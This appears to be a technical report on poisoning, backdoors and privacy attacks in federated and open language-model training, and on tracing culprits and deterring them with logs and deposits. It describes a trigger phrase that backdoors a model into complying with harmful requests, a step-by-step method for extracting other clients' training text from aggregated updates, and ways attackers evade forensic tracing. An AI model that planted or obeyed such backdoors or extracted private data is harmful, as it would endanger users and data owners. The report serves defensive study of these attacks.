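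### Poison divided between training stages

Different groups may carry out different stages of a model's training, and an attacker can split poisoned data across those stages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and then trained them on pairs of a better and a worse answer, known as preferences. Their backdoor made a model comply with a harmful request if the request ended with "I need an honest answer, no games."

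In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, or about 22 examples, had almost no effect after clean preference training. Poisoning only the preference data was fully effective when 2% of the pairs were poisoned, but not with less. When the refusals were already poisoned, 1% of the pairs was enough for a success rate close to 100%. In another kind of preference training, which uses a separate reward model, poisoning 2% of the refusals or 5% of the preference pairs had little effect alone, but doing both restored the backdoor. Someone testing each stage separately would have judged both contributions harmless.

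Clean preference training removed the fine-tuning backdoor here, but Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor survived it. A likely reason is that the preference data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the fine-tuning backdoor, while nothing in the clean data contradicted what the other models had learned about file paths. A group therefore cannot count on later training to remove poison it missed.

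### What an update reveals

Inspecting each peer's updates might catch some poisoned data, but an update can also reveal private data. In many language models, each token has its own row of numbers in the first layer. If the model uses a separate table for its output, the gradient is non-zero only in the rows for tokens in the batch, so an update reveals which words were in the peer's data.

Updates can leak images too. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, from a single round and without interfering with training. *TIGER* (2026) distinguishes such passive observers from a malicious server, which alters the model it sends out so that the updates leak more. Requiring the server to sign every model can help against the malicious server, because two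 clients who receive different versions for the same round then have proof of equivocation.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server but lets it compute the sum. Suppose A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and −100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 11:

- A sends 3 + 20 + 7 = 30
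- B sends 5 − 20 + 11 = −4
- C sends −100 − 7 − 11 = −118

The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets 30 − 4 − 118 = −92, which equals 3 + 5 − 100. Real systems calculate modulo a large number and choose masks from the whole range, so a single masked value reveals nothing about the original value. They also let the remaining peers reconstruct the masks of a peer that drops out, since those masks would otherwise stay in the sum.

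The server now has the average, about −31, but it cannot determine whether one peer sent −100 or all three sent something near −31. It cannot use the median, which would be 3, or any other rule that compares updates. It may hold C's signature on −118, but this proves nothing about C's update while the masks are secret.

A peer can also corrupt the sum by using the wrong mask. If C used 8 instead of the 7 it shares with A, the sum would be off by one, and a random mask would make the sum useless. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum. Their own system detects when the masks do not cancel, but the server then abandons the round and tries again with other clients, without identifying who was at fault.

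### Reading text from the sum

Masks do not fully protect the data either, because the sum can reveal text. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, describe an attack by an ordinary participant who follows the protocol. Every participant sees the model before and after a round, and can work out the average update G from the difference. With c participants, one whose own update is g can then calculate the average of the others:

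R = (c · G − g) / (c − 1)

In the example, A would get (−92 − 3)/2 = −47.5, the average of 5 and −100. For a language model, the attack continues in four steps:

1. The attacker lists the tokens that R contains.
2. It builds candidate sentences from them, word by word, guided by the gradient of the output layer and by what the model considers fluent.
3. It computes the gradient of each candidate and keeps those whose gradient appears in R at a consistent strength.
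4. It subtracts the confirmed sentences from R and searches again in what is left.

With four clients and 32 film-review sentences from each, the attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences. Repeated subtraction raised the total to 100, all word for word, with no false ones. Earlier methods failed once the combined text had more tokens than the model's hidden dimension (the length of its internal vectors). This attack still recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences when the text had up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension.

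The attack works fully only on models with a particular layer design. Recovery falls towards zero as more text goes into the sum, and a third of the sentences it reported for longer emails were false. A large pretraining run combines far more text in each step than the attack can handle, but it may well work against a few hospitals that fine-tune a model together.

Limiting the size of updates did not affect the attack, but random noise stopped exact recovery at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. However, strong noise makes the model less accurate and complicates audits. To replay a noisy update, an auditor needs the seed that produced the noise, and anyone with the seed can subtract the noise.

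### Proving that a hidden update is small

A peer can prove a property of its update without revealing the update. In RoFL, each peer commits to each number w in its update as gʷhʳ, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group and r is the mask. Multiplying all the peers' commitments adds their exponents, so the server still obtains the sum. Each peer also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its numbers are within a limit. If the proof fails, the server rejects the update and flags the sender. With a limit of 10, C could no longer send −100, but it could still send −10, which would make the sum −2 although both honest updates are positive.

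Lycklama and colleagues measured the time per training round with 48 clients:

| Model | Secure aggregation only | With a limit on the length of the whole update | With a limit on each number, checked on a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 19,000 parameters | 2 s | 131 s | 20 s |
| Image classifier, 273,000 parameters | 21 s | 2,250 s | 131 s |
| Text generator, 818,000 parameters | 881 s | 5,623 s | 1,114 s |

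The two largest figures in the third column are extrapolations. Sampling saves so much because the server chooses which numbers to check after the peers commit to all of them. If at least 0.5% of an update's numbers break the limit, the probability that about 3,700 random checks miss them all is at most about 10⁻⁸, however large the model is. An attack that works by changing fewer numbers would be more likely to escape detection.

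Sampling does not reduce the traffic, which was 24 to 25 times that of ordinary secure aggregation. An update of 262,000 numbers took up 51 megabytes. At the same rate, a billion-parameter update would take up about 195 gigabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes unprotected.

Later systems have lower overhead. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report that *ACORN* takes less than 80 seconds of computation per client for updates of 250,000 numbers, about half of what RoFL needed without sampling for updates of a similar size. *Armadillo* ensures that the server always gets the sum of the valid updates. It needs a constant number of message rounds, while a robust version of ACORN needs more as the group grows. The models involved are still small by current standards.

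*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows any check that can be written as additions and multiplications with public parameters, such as a comparison with a reference update. The server removes updates that fail and continues with the rest. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a training step for a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the length of the update and with the square of the number of clients, and the speed tests used updates of only 1,000 numbers by default. EIFFeL assumes that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious and that every honest update passes the check. The second assumption is doubtful when honest clients hold very different data.

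None of these proofs shows that an update came from training, or what data the peer used. Lycklama and colleagues demonstrated this gap themselves by setting the limit at 1.5 times the median update size and letting an attacker control one client out of 30 or 40 in every round. An attempt to make the model misread common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, had a success rate below 10%. Attacks on rare inputs did better when given enough rounds. The model misread half of the European-style sevens as ones after 75 rounds, and half of the pictures of one airline's planes as trucks after 500. Honest clients had hardly any such pictures, so they did little to correct the error. Clients could also plant these backdoors by training honestly on mislabelled pictures.

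Lycklama and colleagues consider the patient attacker unlikely in a system that picks a few clients from hundreds of thousands of devices each round. This is reasonable for phones, but in a group of 16 or 100 permanent peers, every peer takes part in every round.

### Sums over small groups

The server can also divide the peers into small groups and learn one sum for each group. Suppose 99 of 100 peers send 1, one sends −100, and each group has ten members. Nine groups then average 1 and the other averages −9.1. The server can take the median of the ten averages, much as in bucketing, and narrow the search for the faulty peer to the ten in the outlying group.

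Forming new groups each round narrows down the suspects. Each honest peer has a 9/99, or 1 in 11, chance of landing in the attacker's group. After three rounds of attack, the chance that at least one honest peer has been in the attacker's group every time is only about 7%, so the server can usually identify the attacker. This method requires no proofs and very little extra computation, but it only works if the attack is visible in a group's average, which a careful backdoor is not. An honest peer with very unusual data would stand out in the same way as an attacker.

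Small groups also weaken privacy. When four clients contributed eight email sentences each, the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered all 32 if they were at most 48 tokens long. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack on models whose first layer connects every input to every unit. The attack recovers examples from securely aggregated models and then groups them by the client they came from. A peer that colludes with the server can subtract its own update from the group's sum, so each honest update is combined with even fewer others.

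### Opening a disputed update

A group can keep updates hidden and open one only after an accusation. If C has committed to its update, it can reveal the update, −100, and the random number it used in the commitment, and anyone can check that they match. Opening the commitment takes almost no computation, but the update may reveal C's training data. A malicious peer could accuse honest ones to read their updates, so the group needs a good reason to open one, such as a failed proof or a suspicious group sum.

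EIFFeL settles one kind of dispute without this risk. Each client splits its update into shares, one for each other client. If up to m clients may be malicious, any m + 1 shares are enough to reconstruct the update, while m shares reveal nothing about it. Clients report shares that do not match the sender's public check values. If more than m clients report the same sender, at least one reporter is honest, and the server excludes the sender. Otherwise, the reporting clients hand the disputed shares to the server, which checks them. Only malicious clients would falsely report an honest sender, and they already hold those shares, so at most m shares become known and the update stays secret.

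An honest client that the server wrongly excludes can also show that its update passed, because the clients publish their parts of each verification result. The other honest clients then stop the round. For the chosen check, this comes close to the accountability that PeerReview provides.

Such evidence shows whether an update passed the check, and an opened update also shows which numbers the peer sent, but neither shows that the data were genuine. If C opens its update of −100 and the group asks how C computed it, C can still present the example x = 10, y = 30. If C had committed to its data before the run, the group could at least check that the data included this example.

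## Tracing a backdoor found after training

Sometimes the first sign of poisoned data is an error by the finished model. Suppose an image classifier labels a truck as a bird because the picture has a small pattern in one corner. The group has the model, the picture and records of the run, and wants to find the peer who trained this behavior into the model. The records must include each peer's individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides, so the group has to decide before the run whether it may later want to trace a backdoor.

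### Scoring each peer's influence

Let z be the picture together with the wrong label, "bird". The loss on z, ℓ(z; θ), is low when the model gives that label confidently. An update uᵢ from peer i, applied with step size r, changes the parameters from θ to θ + r·uᵢ. If the step is small, the gradient gives a good estimate of the effect:

ℓ(z; θ + r·uᵢ) − ℓ(z; θ) ≈ r · ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), uᵢ⟩

A negative result means that the update made the wrong label more likely. The influence score of peer i adds up these effects over all the rounds t that the group has stored, with the sign reversed:

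sᵢ = −Σₜ rₜ · ⟨∇ℓ(z; θₜ), uᵢₜ⟩

When a server averages n updates, each moves the model only 1/n as far, but this factor is the same for every peer, so it does not change their ranking. The calculation takes one gradient per stored model and one inner product per stored update, which is very little computation compared with training.

For example, take a model with two parameters. Increasing the first makes "bird" more likely for any picture, and increasing the second does so only for pictures that contain the pattern. The group has stored two rounds, r is 0.1, and the gradient of the loss on z is (−1, −2) in the first round and (−1, −1) in the second.

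| Peer | Update in round 1 | Update in round 2 | Score on the truck | Score on a random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

For C, the inner products are −4 and −1, so its score on the truck is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the same as B's. C planted the backdoor. B is honest but has many pictures of birds, so its updates make the model more likely to output "bird" for any image, including the truck.

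### From scores to a verdict

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, which separates B from C with a second score, s′. The server calculates s′ in the same way as the first score, but for an input without the trigger, such as an image of random pixels labelled "bird". In the example, the gradient for that image is (−1, 0) in both rounds, which gives the last column of the table.

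The server then groups peers with similar pairs of scores into clusters, and treats every cluster with a positive average s as suspicious. It divides each suspicious cluster's average s′ by its average s, and flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the suspicious clusters together. If B and C represented clusters of equal size, their ratios would be 1 and 0 and the overall ratio would be 0.5, so the server would flag C and clear B.

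The tests used four image datasets and one of tweets, with 100 peers (40 for one dataset), a fifth of them malicious. The server kept records from every tenth round. The tests ran three attacks on each dataset, including a backdoor version of "A Little Is Enough". FLForensics classified every peer correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. Across the other four, it missed a total of three attackers and flagged six honest peers. A version that used only the first score flagged 10–16% of the honest peers in 13 of the 15 combinations, so peers like B are a common problem.

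Robust aggregation did not interfere with the tracing, but it did not always stop the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one backdoor worked on 68% of triggered pictures under plain averaging and on 95% under the trimmed mean.

Attackers who try to evade FLForensics mostly weaken their own attack. When they poisoned each round with a probability of one half, the backdoor's success rate fell from 68% to 55%, and FLForensics missed 10% of the attackers. With a probability of one fifth, it missed 35% of them, but the backdoor succeeded only 20% of the time. The paper reports no test of attackers who know which rounds the server keeps and behave honestly only in those rounds. A group could keep attackers from knowing this in advance by choosing the rounds at random after the peers have sent their updates, much as BTARD chooses its validators.

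Another flaw matters more for accountability. The method flags at least one peer whenever any cluster has a positive average score, because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios and at least one suspicious cluster is always at or below it. In two tests where the backdoor had failed almost completely, the method flagged ten honest peers and none of the 20 attackers.

The paper also proves that attackers score at least as high on the bad example as honest peers that have little data for the target label, and that s′ − s is no larger for an attacker than for any honest peer. These theorems assume that the loss changes linearly within each step, that all peers take part in every stored round, and that in each of these rounds every attacker's update favours the wrong answer at least as much as every honest update does. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions may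 fail in practice. Even when they hold, the theorems only rank the peers and do not limit how many honest ones the clustering will flag.

Storing 150 rounds of the CIFAR-10 run took 15.2 GB. With only ten rounds, FLForensics still found all the attackers but flagged three honest peers. But the networks were small, and for a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, 150 rounds of updates from 100 peers would take 30 terabytes.

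### Finding the poisoned examples

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, described an earlier method, which traces a bad answer to training examples instead of peers. It works by elimination:

1. For each example, estimate how the last layer's parameters would change if the model forgot it, and use these estimates to sort the examples into two clusters.
2. Make the model forget one cluster, by briefly training it to give all labels equal probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
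3. If the loss on the bad example has not risen, the cluster is innocent. Discard it, split what remains and repeat until no more clusters can go.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the loss on the attack example started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned the poisoned one. Over nine combinations of attack and dataset, 98.4–99.8% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it identified 96.8–99.9% of all poisoned examples. The method took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU.

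The method needs all the training data in one place, which federated learning rules out. The FLForensics tests applied it to the peers' private data anyway and counted the suspicious examples each peer held. This flagged one in eight honest peers as malicious in both trigger attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Language models

Most of these results come from image classifiers, which give one label per picture. A language model's answer consists of many tokens, and much of it comes from pre-training rather than from any peer.

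*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) scores each peer's contribution to a bad answer. For each token of the answer, it replaces a layer of the shared model with the same layer from one peer's model and measures how strongly its output favours that token. It does this for only some of the layers near the end of the network and adds up the scores over the whole answer. In tests with four models of 270 million to 1 billion parameters, two of six peers had trained on a backdoor. The highest-scoring peer was one of those two in 98.6% of cases on average, and scoring an answer took one to two seconds.

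With 55 peers, accuracy was 92% for one model and 95% for another. A random guess would have been right 45% of the time, because 25 of the 55 had trained on the backdoor, so these results are less impressive than they look. Gill and colleagues also report a wide gap between peers that had trained on the backdoor and those that had not, but their final step exaggerates differences. It converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so a 10-point lead becomes a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. They did not report a test in which attackers plant a backdoor early and then stop. Every honest peer after that would start from a model that already has the backdoor, and might pass it on.

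*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares fine-tuning examples by their effect on a language model's internal representations. With 250 poisoned examples among 5,000, it found the poison with almost 100% precision, while methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because clean and poisoned examples were so alike. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces a loss of safety in language models to training data. These methods help identify a peer only if the group knows who supplied each example.

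Searching the training data for text that resembles the bad answer may find nothing. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in its training data. Poisoned data made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

### Rerunning training without a suspect

An influence score is an estimate. A more direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect and check whether it still classifies the truck as a bird. Each test takes as much computation as the original run, and the honest peers have to take part again if their data are private. For Agora's 40-day run with 330 contributor nodes, leaving out each node in turn would take about 36 years on the same hardware. Influence scores can narrow the tests to a few suspects. But training involves chance, so the group would have to fix every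 random seed or repeat each test several times.

Leaving out one peer at a time can give a misleading result when several peers supply poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor and 100 were not. If five peers supply 100 each, leaving out any one of them still leaves 400, so the backdoor survives and all five pass the test, even though their documents together are its only cause.

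*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If some model fits the clean data and the poisoned data each as well as any model can, then mixing the two in any proportion gives the same set of best models. Removing one of several copies of the poison changes only the proportion, so perfect retraining still produces a model from that set.

A test that needs less computation makes the finished model forget one peer's data instead of retraining it. Rose and colleagues compared this test with their own method, UTrace, which scores each training example by how well its gradient aligns with that of the bad example. UTrace then averages each data owner's highest scores, using the top 32 in most of the image tests. An example's score depends on its own gradient, not on how many other owners hold a copy. The table shows the share of malicious owners each method identified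 on CIFAR-10, with one or four malicious owners out of ten. Rose and colleagues set the thresholds so that about one in a thousand honest owners would be accused over an ordinary error.

| Attack | Forgetting, 1 malicious | Forgetting, 4 malicious | UTrace, 1 malicious | UTrace, 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a fixed wrong label | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Trigger with noisy labels | 22% | 0% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
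| Wrong labels on similar pictures | 92% | 1.6% | 72% | 24% |
| Hidden trigger, correct labels | 79% | 9% | 35% | 0.2% |
| One target picture, correct labels | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Both methods still work when an ordinary trigger is spread over four owners. If the attackers also add noise to the labels, forgetting finds none of the four, while UTrace still finds nearly all of them. When the attack puts wrong labels on similar pictures, UTrace finds about a quarter of the malicious owners and forgetting finds hardly any. In the last two attacks, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels and differ only slightly from clean ones, and neither method finds many of the four malicious owners. An attacker who can join under several names can therefore make tracing much harder without using more poisoned data.

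UTrace also works when the servers cannot see the data, because they compute jointly on encrypted pieces of it. This is slow. Preparing the records for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours when the servers followed the protocol, compared with 696 hours for an earlier system based on forgetting. Each trace then took less than a minute on a local network.

### Which errors to trace

All these methods start from an error that someone has noticed and suspects was planted. A carefully made backdoor may cause no errors until the attacker uses it. *ToxScreen* (2026) studies how to tell whether a language model has a backdoor when the training data is no longer available. Some backdoored models had unusual results on truthfulness tests or were generally easier to jailbreak, but others may show neither sign.

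Tracing an ordinary error can only produce innocent suspects, so FLForensics checks for such errors. It treats an error as ordinary if s and s′ are of similar size in every suspicious cluster. The check was right for 48 of 50 triggered inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors, but ordinary errors are far more common than triggered inputs. The CIFAR-10 model in these tests misclassified about 1,700 of 10,000 clean test pictures. At that error rate, a group that ran the check on all of them would start about 34 false investigations.

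An attacker can also design the faulty input so that the trace leads to an innocent data provider. Shan and colleagues warn of this "false flag" and recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports the error is honest. Other peers can confirm the error by running the model on the reported input, but this does not show where the input came from.

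### What a signed log adds

FLForensics assumes an honest server. A dishonest server could frame a peer by replacing its stored update with a poisoned one. If every peer signs its updates and enters their hashes in a tamper-evident log, the server can't do this, and an attacker can't later deny having sent an update. Anyone with the stored models and updates can recalculate the scores. Shan and colleagues say that blaming a data provider requires tamper-resistant records of where the data came from, but they leave these records to future work.

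The log contains only hashes, so somebody still has to store the updates, possibly for years. Random projections can reduce the storage needed. Rose and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a vector with fewer numbers but roughly preserves the gradient's inner products with other vectors. If a group reduced each update to 10,000 numbers of four bytes, the 30 terabytes in the earlier example would become 600 megabytes. The error in each inner product would typically be about 1% of the product of the two vectors' norms. This could hide a weak influence in one round but would partly average out over many. Before discarding a full update, peers would have to check the reduced version against it.

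Even with a log, a high score does not prove a fault, and the same is true of SENTINEL's signals. Everyone who recalculated B's score would get 0.5, but the score does not measure whether B followed the protocol, so B could not clear itself by showing that it had.

The scores are more useful for deciding what to replay, because they show which peers and rounds contributed most to the bad answer. If the replay gives the same updates, the cause is in the batches, and someone has to look at the examples in them.

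### Repairing the model

Finding the culprit does not remove the backdoor. Subtracting the culprit's updates from the final model would take almost no computation, but it would not undo their influence on the honest peers' later updates, which those peers calculated on a model that already contained the culprit's updates.

Rolling back is more reliable. The group returns to a stored model from before the culprit's first contribution and trains again from there. It has to repeat 6,000 steps if the culprit joined at step 4,000 of 10,000, and the whole run if the culprit was there from the start. The group could save work by running the bad example through the stored models and returning to the last one that answers correctly. But a backdoor can build up for a long time before it works, and any part that model had already learned would remain.

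The FLForensics tests include one such retraining, after a trace that missed two of the 20 attackers. The share of target pictures given the wrong label fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. The two remaining attackers may account for some of the 5.6%, but a clean model would probably also get some of these unusual pictures wrong.

FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues published in 2023, uses the stored history to rebuild a model without retraining from scratch and with little computation or communication by the peers. To estimate what an honest peer would have sent to the repaired model, a server can add H times the difference between the repaired and old models to the peer's old update, the same formula FLDetector uses for its predictions. The estimates become less accurate as the two models move apart, so the peers would have to calculate some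 real updates. A server that did this for every round would also need to store every round's updates, which would take about 152 GB instead of 15.2 GB for the CIFAR-10 run, and 300 terabytes for the billion-parameter model with 100 peers and the same 1,500 rounds. Random projections would not help because the server needs the full updates.

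## Identities and penalties in open training runs

A group has to keep the culprit out before it repairs its model. A signed log identifies a peer only by its key, so the others expel a peer by refusing messages signed with that key. The owner can then generate a new key on a laptop in less than a second and apply to join again. Haeberlen and colleagues concluded that a finite number of faulty peers can cause trouble only for a finite time, but the number of faulty peers has no limit when anyone can keep generating keys.

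### What an attacker can do with many keys

An attacker can also use many keys at once, in a Sybil attack. Suppose a group has 100 peers, 20 of them faulty, and assigns each peer eight random witnesses. The chance that a given peer's witnesses are all faulty is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. If the attacker registers another 300 keys, 320 of 400 peers are faulty, and the chance rises to 0.8⁸, or 17%. Each peer would then need 58 witnesses, by PeerReview's formula, to keep the chance that any peer has only faulty witnesses at one in a thousand, and the attacker could respond by registering more keys.

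Methods that need an honest majority fail sooner. Against 80 honest peers, an attacker with 81 keys can control a median or win a vote. BTARD's removal rule lets a peer expel another if it also leaves, so an attacker with 80 throwaway keys could remove all 80 honest peers.

### Making identities costly

An authority could check passports or company records and issue each applicant one PeerReview identity certificate. An expelled peer would then need somebody else's identity to return, and the group would know whom to sue. But everyone would have to trust the authority, and volunteers would lose their anonymity. By contrast, the white paper for Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token, describes contributors "who can exist globally and anonymously" (quoted in *Bittensor Protocol*, 2025).

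A group can also vet its own members. *Covenant-72B* gives two examples: INTELLECT-1, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 nodes, and Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Vetting suits a few dozen organisations that can be held to their commitments, but it excludes most of the volunteers an open run is meant to attract.

BTARD's admission rule, the trial period of Gorbunov and colleagues, requires newcomers to compute honestly for many consecutive steps instead of showing documents. An attacker who wants ten identities has to do the work of ten peers, so its influence depends on its computing power and not on how many keys it has. If the trial lasted 1,000 steps and the group caught the attacker after 14 bad ones, the attacker would have done 1,000 steps of honest work to sabotage 14. However, honest newcomers must do the same trial work, and the rule cannot stop an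 attacker who rents more hardware than all the honest peers have.

The remaining option is to require a deposit for each identity, which the group returns when a peer leaves in good standing and keeps if it catches the peer misbehaving. Deposits deter attackers mainly by making them lose money when caught. An attacker who is never caught gets every deposit back, so holding many identities costs little more than the interest the deposits would have earned.

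### How large a deposit has to be

Let g be the payment a peer would collect for a step it did not compute, p the chance that the group catches it, and D the deposit. A cheat gains g with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so its average profit is

(1 − p) · g − p · D

Cheating therefore loses money on average when

D > g · (1 − p) / p

With 16 peers, seven attackers and two validators, BTARD's probability p of catching a peer each time it cheats is about 0.07, so the deposit has to exceed 13.3 times the gain g from cheating once. The same deposit deters a peer that cheats at every step, because such a peer cheats undetected (1 − p)/p times on average before the group catches it. If the peer keeps the last payment even when caught, the minimum deposit rises slightly to g/p, or 14.3 times the gain.

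Rarer checks save computation but require larger deposits. Pocket Network's *Probabilistic Proofs (Shannon)* gives an example for a blockchain service unrelated to training. With a threshold of 20 tokens and a 1% chance of a check, the formula gives a penalty of 1,980 tokens, and Pocket Network arrives at 2,000. Instead of requiring newcomers to pay upfront, a training group could withhold their first earnings until these cover the deposit.

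### Saboteurs and unlucky honest peers

The calculation works for free-riders because the group knows what it pays them, but a saboteur's reward comes from outside and the group may not know its size. Suppose a step pays $1 and a backdoor is worth $1 million to whoever plants it. A $14 deposit deters free-riders, but if one bad step could plant the backdoor, deterring a saboteur would take a deposit of more than $13 million.

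Slow sabotage is easier to deter. If the backdoor took 100 bad steps, each with a 7% chance of detection, the attacker would have only a 0.07% chance of escaping, and a deposit of about $700 would be enough. This assumes that replay can reveal the bad steps and that the group undoes the damage after catching the attacker. The group also has to guess what the backdoor is worth.

Wrongful convictions make deposits expensive for honest peers. If an honest peer has a chance f of losing its deposit at each step, it loses f · D on average. With the smallest deposit that deters cheating, this equals

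g · (1 − p) · f/p

When p is 0.07 and honest peers are a tenth as likely as cheats to lose their deposits, the deposit costs honest peers about 9% of their pay. That could be more than a volunteer has left after paying for electricity. A company with hundreds of machines can treat such losses as a running cost, but a hobbyist with one graphics card may prefer not to join.

### Open runs since 2025

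Nearly all the public information about open training runs comes from the companies behind them, which have an interest in appearing secure. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Templar-1B in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. It is, to their knowledge, the first language model that anyone could help pre-train without approval. Covenant-72B, a much larger model, used the same checking system. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report on a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect. Consilience ran on Psyche, a network built by the company Nous Research.

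| Run | Parameters | Who could join | What outside peers sent | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | Anyone | Updates | Validators with deposits |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs | Updates | A validator on the same blockchain |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Anyone with suitable hardware | Written answers | Trusted validators |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved contributors | Updates | Other peers, as witnesses |

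### Gauntlet

Gauntlet, the checking system behind Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, pays peers according to how much their updates improve the model. It does not prescribe an exact computation, so peers may use extra data or change their settings. This encourages them to find better methods, and Templar-1B did learn faster in the first half of its run than a conventional comparison run. But without a prescribed computation, a validator has nothing to replay and can't prove that an update is wrong.

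Instead, the validator applies a peer's update Δ to the model θ on its own and measures how far the loss L falls on a random sample of training text D:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where β is a small step size. These scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator converts them into a rating based on how each peer ranks against others, much like a chess rating.

Peers upload their updates to storage that everyone can read, using access keys posted on the Bittensor blockchain. A lazy peer could therefore copy somebody else's update, or submit one update under several names. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own piece of text in every round. The validator tests whether the update lowers the loss more on that text than on random text, and records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Gauntlet multiplies the peer's rating by the running average of these results, which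 stays close to zero for a peer that ignores its assignment.

Payment is proportional to the square of the amount by which a peer's final score exceeds the lowest one. If a party splits its hardware among ten names and each scores a tenth as much, together they earn 10 × (1/10)², or a tenth of what a single peer would. Splitting earns more than using one name if each name scores more than 32% of the original score. A party could also train once on the texts assigned to all ten names and submit the result ten times with slight changes. Each copy would probably pass the test of assigned text, so the group would have to recognise the copies in some other way.

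Gauntlet's penalties are mild. Each time a peer sends a late, missing or malformed update, or its copy of the shared model is out of sync, the validator multiplies the peer's average score by 0.75. Five failures in a row reduce the score to 24% of its original value. Templar-1B included only the 15 best-scoring peers in each update, so a failing peer soon fell out of the top 15 and earned less, but it could recover. A peer with a new key started with a score of zero and had to raise it before its updates were included, which gives some protection against peers that return under a new key.

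Validators could test only five peers per round, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a bad update may enter the model before its sender's score falls. They therefore scale all updates to the same length so that no single update can dominate. They also acknowledge that the system may never detect some malicious peers.

At least 70 different identities contributed to Covenant-72B. The validator rejected some submissions as suspected copies. The run also accepted at most 20 updates at a time and left out honest but weak ones, so the number of rejected updates does not show how many were dishonest.

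Bittensor's validators put down deposits and face penalties for dishonest scoring. In Templar-1B, though, the validator with the largest deposit chose the 15 peers by itself. Peers who are paid in a token also depend on whoever controls it, and control over Bittensor's payments later led to an open dispute. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of, among other things, keeping control of the network and suspending the project's token payments. Steeves, who is also a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, replied that he has no power to suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

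### INTELLECT-2 and TOPLOC

In INTELLECT-2, outside workers generated answers to mathematics and programming questions, and a trusted cluster trained the model on those answers. The workers computed no gradients, so they could not send faulty ones. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. A ledger recorded each worker's contributions under its signing key, and validators checked the submitted files. A worker whose file failed the check incurred a financial penalty, known as slashing, and had to leave the pool.

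The main check is TOPLOC, which tests whether a worker used the right model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe how it works:

1. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the activations from the model's last layer and picks the 128 largest. Rounding affects large numbers least.
2. The worker encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes and submits these with the answer.
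3. The validator runs the whole answer through the model in one pass and compares the activations.

The validator rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much. TOPLOC made no errors in tests with different GPUs and software, where honest workers had at most 28 mismatches and a secretly altered prompt caused at least 67. Most of its developers work for Prime Intellect. They acknowledge that small changes to a model, such as slight fine-tuning, are much harder to detect, and that somebody might find prompts with rounding errors so large that honest work fails the check.

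A worker can also pass the check with text that the model did not generate, by running that text through the model and submitting the resulting activations. Ong and colleagues discuss this for text from a smaller model, but it would work equally well for the handwritten answers in Blagoev and colleagues' attack. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked token probabilities, since text from a smaller model contains many tokens to which the large model assigns very low probability. This second check would probably miss a short phrase inserted into an answer of several thousand tokens.

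Workers also ran the tests on the programs they had written. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list confirm that reported scores are within set limits, but not that they are correct, so a worker could perhaps have reported a failed program as a success.

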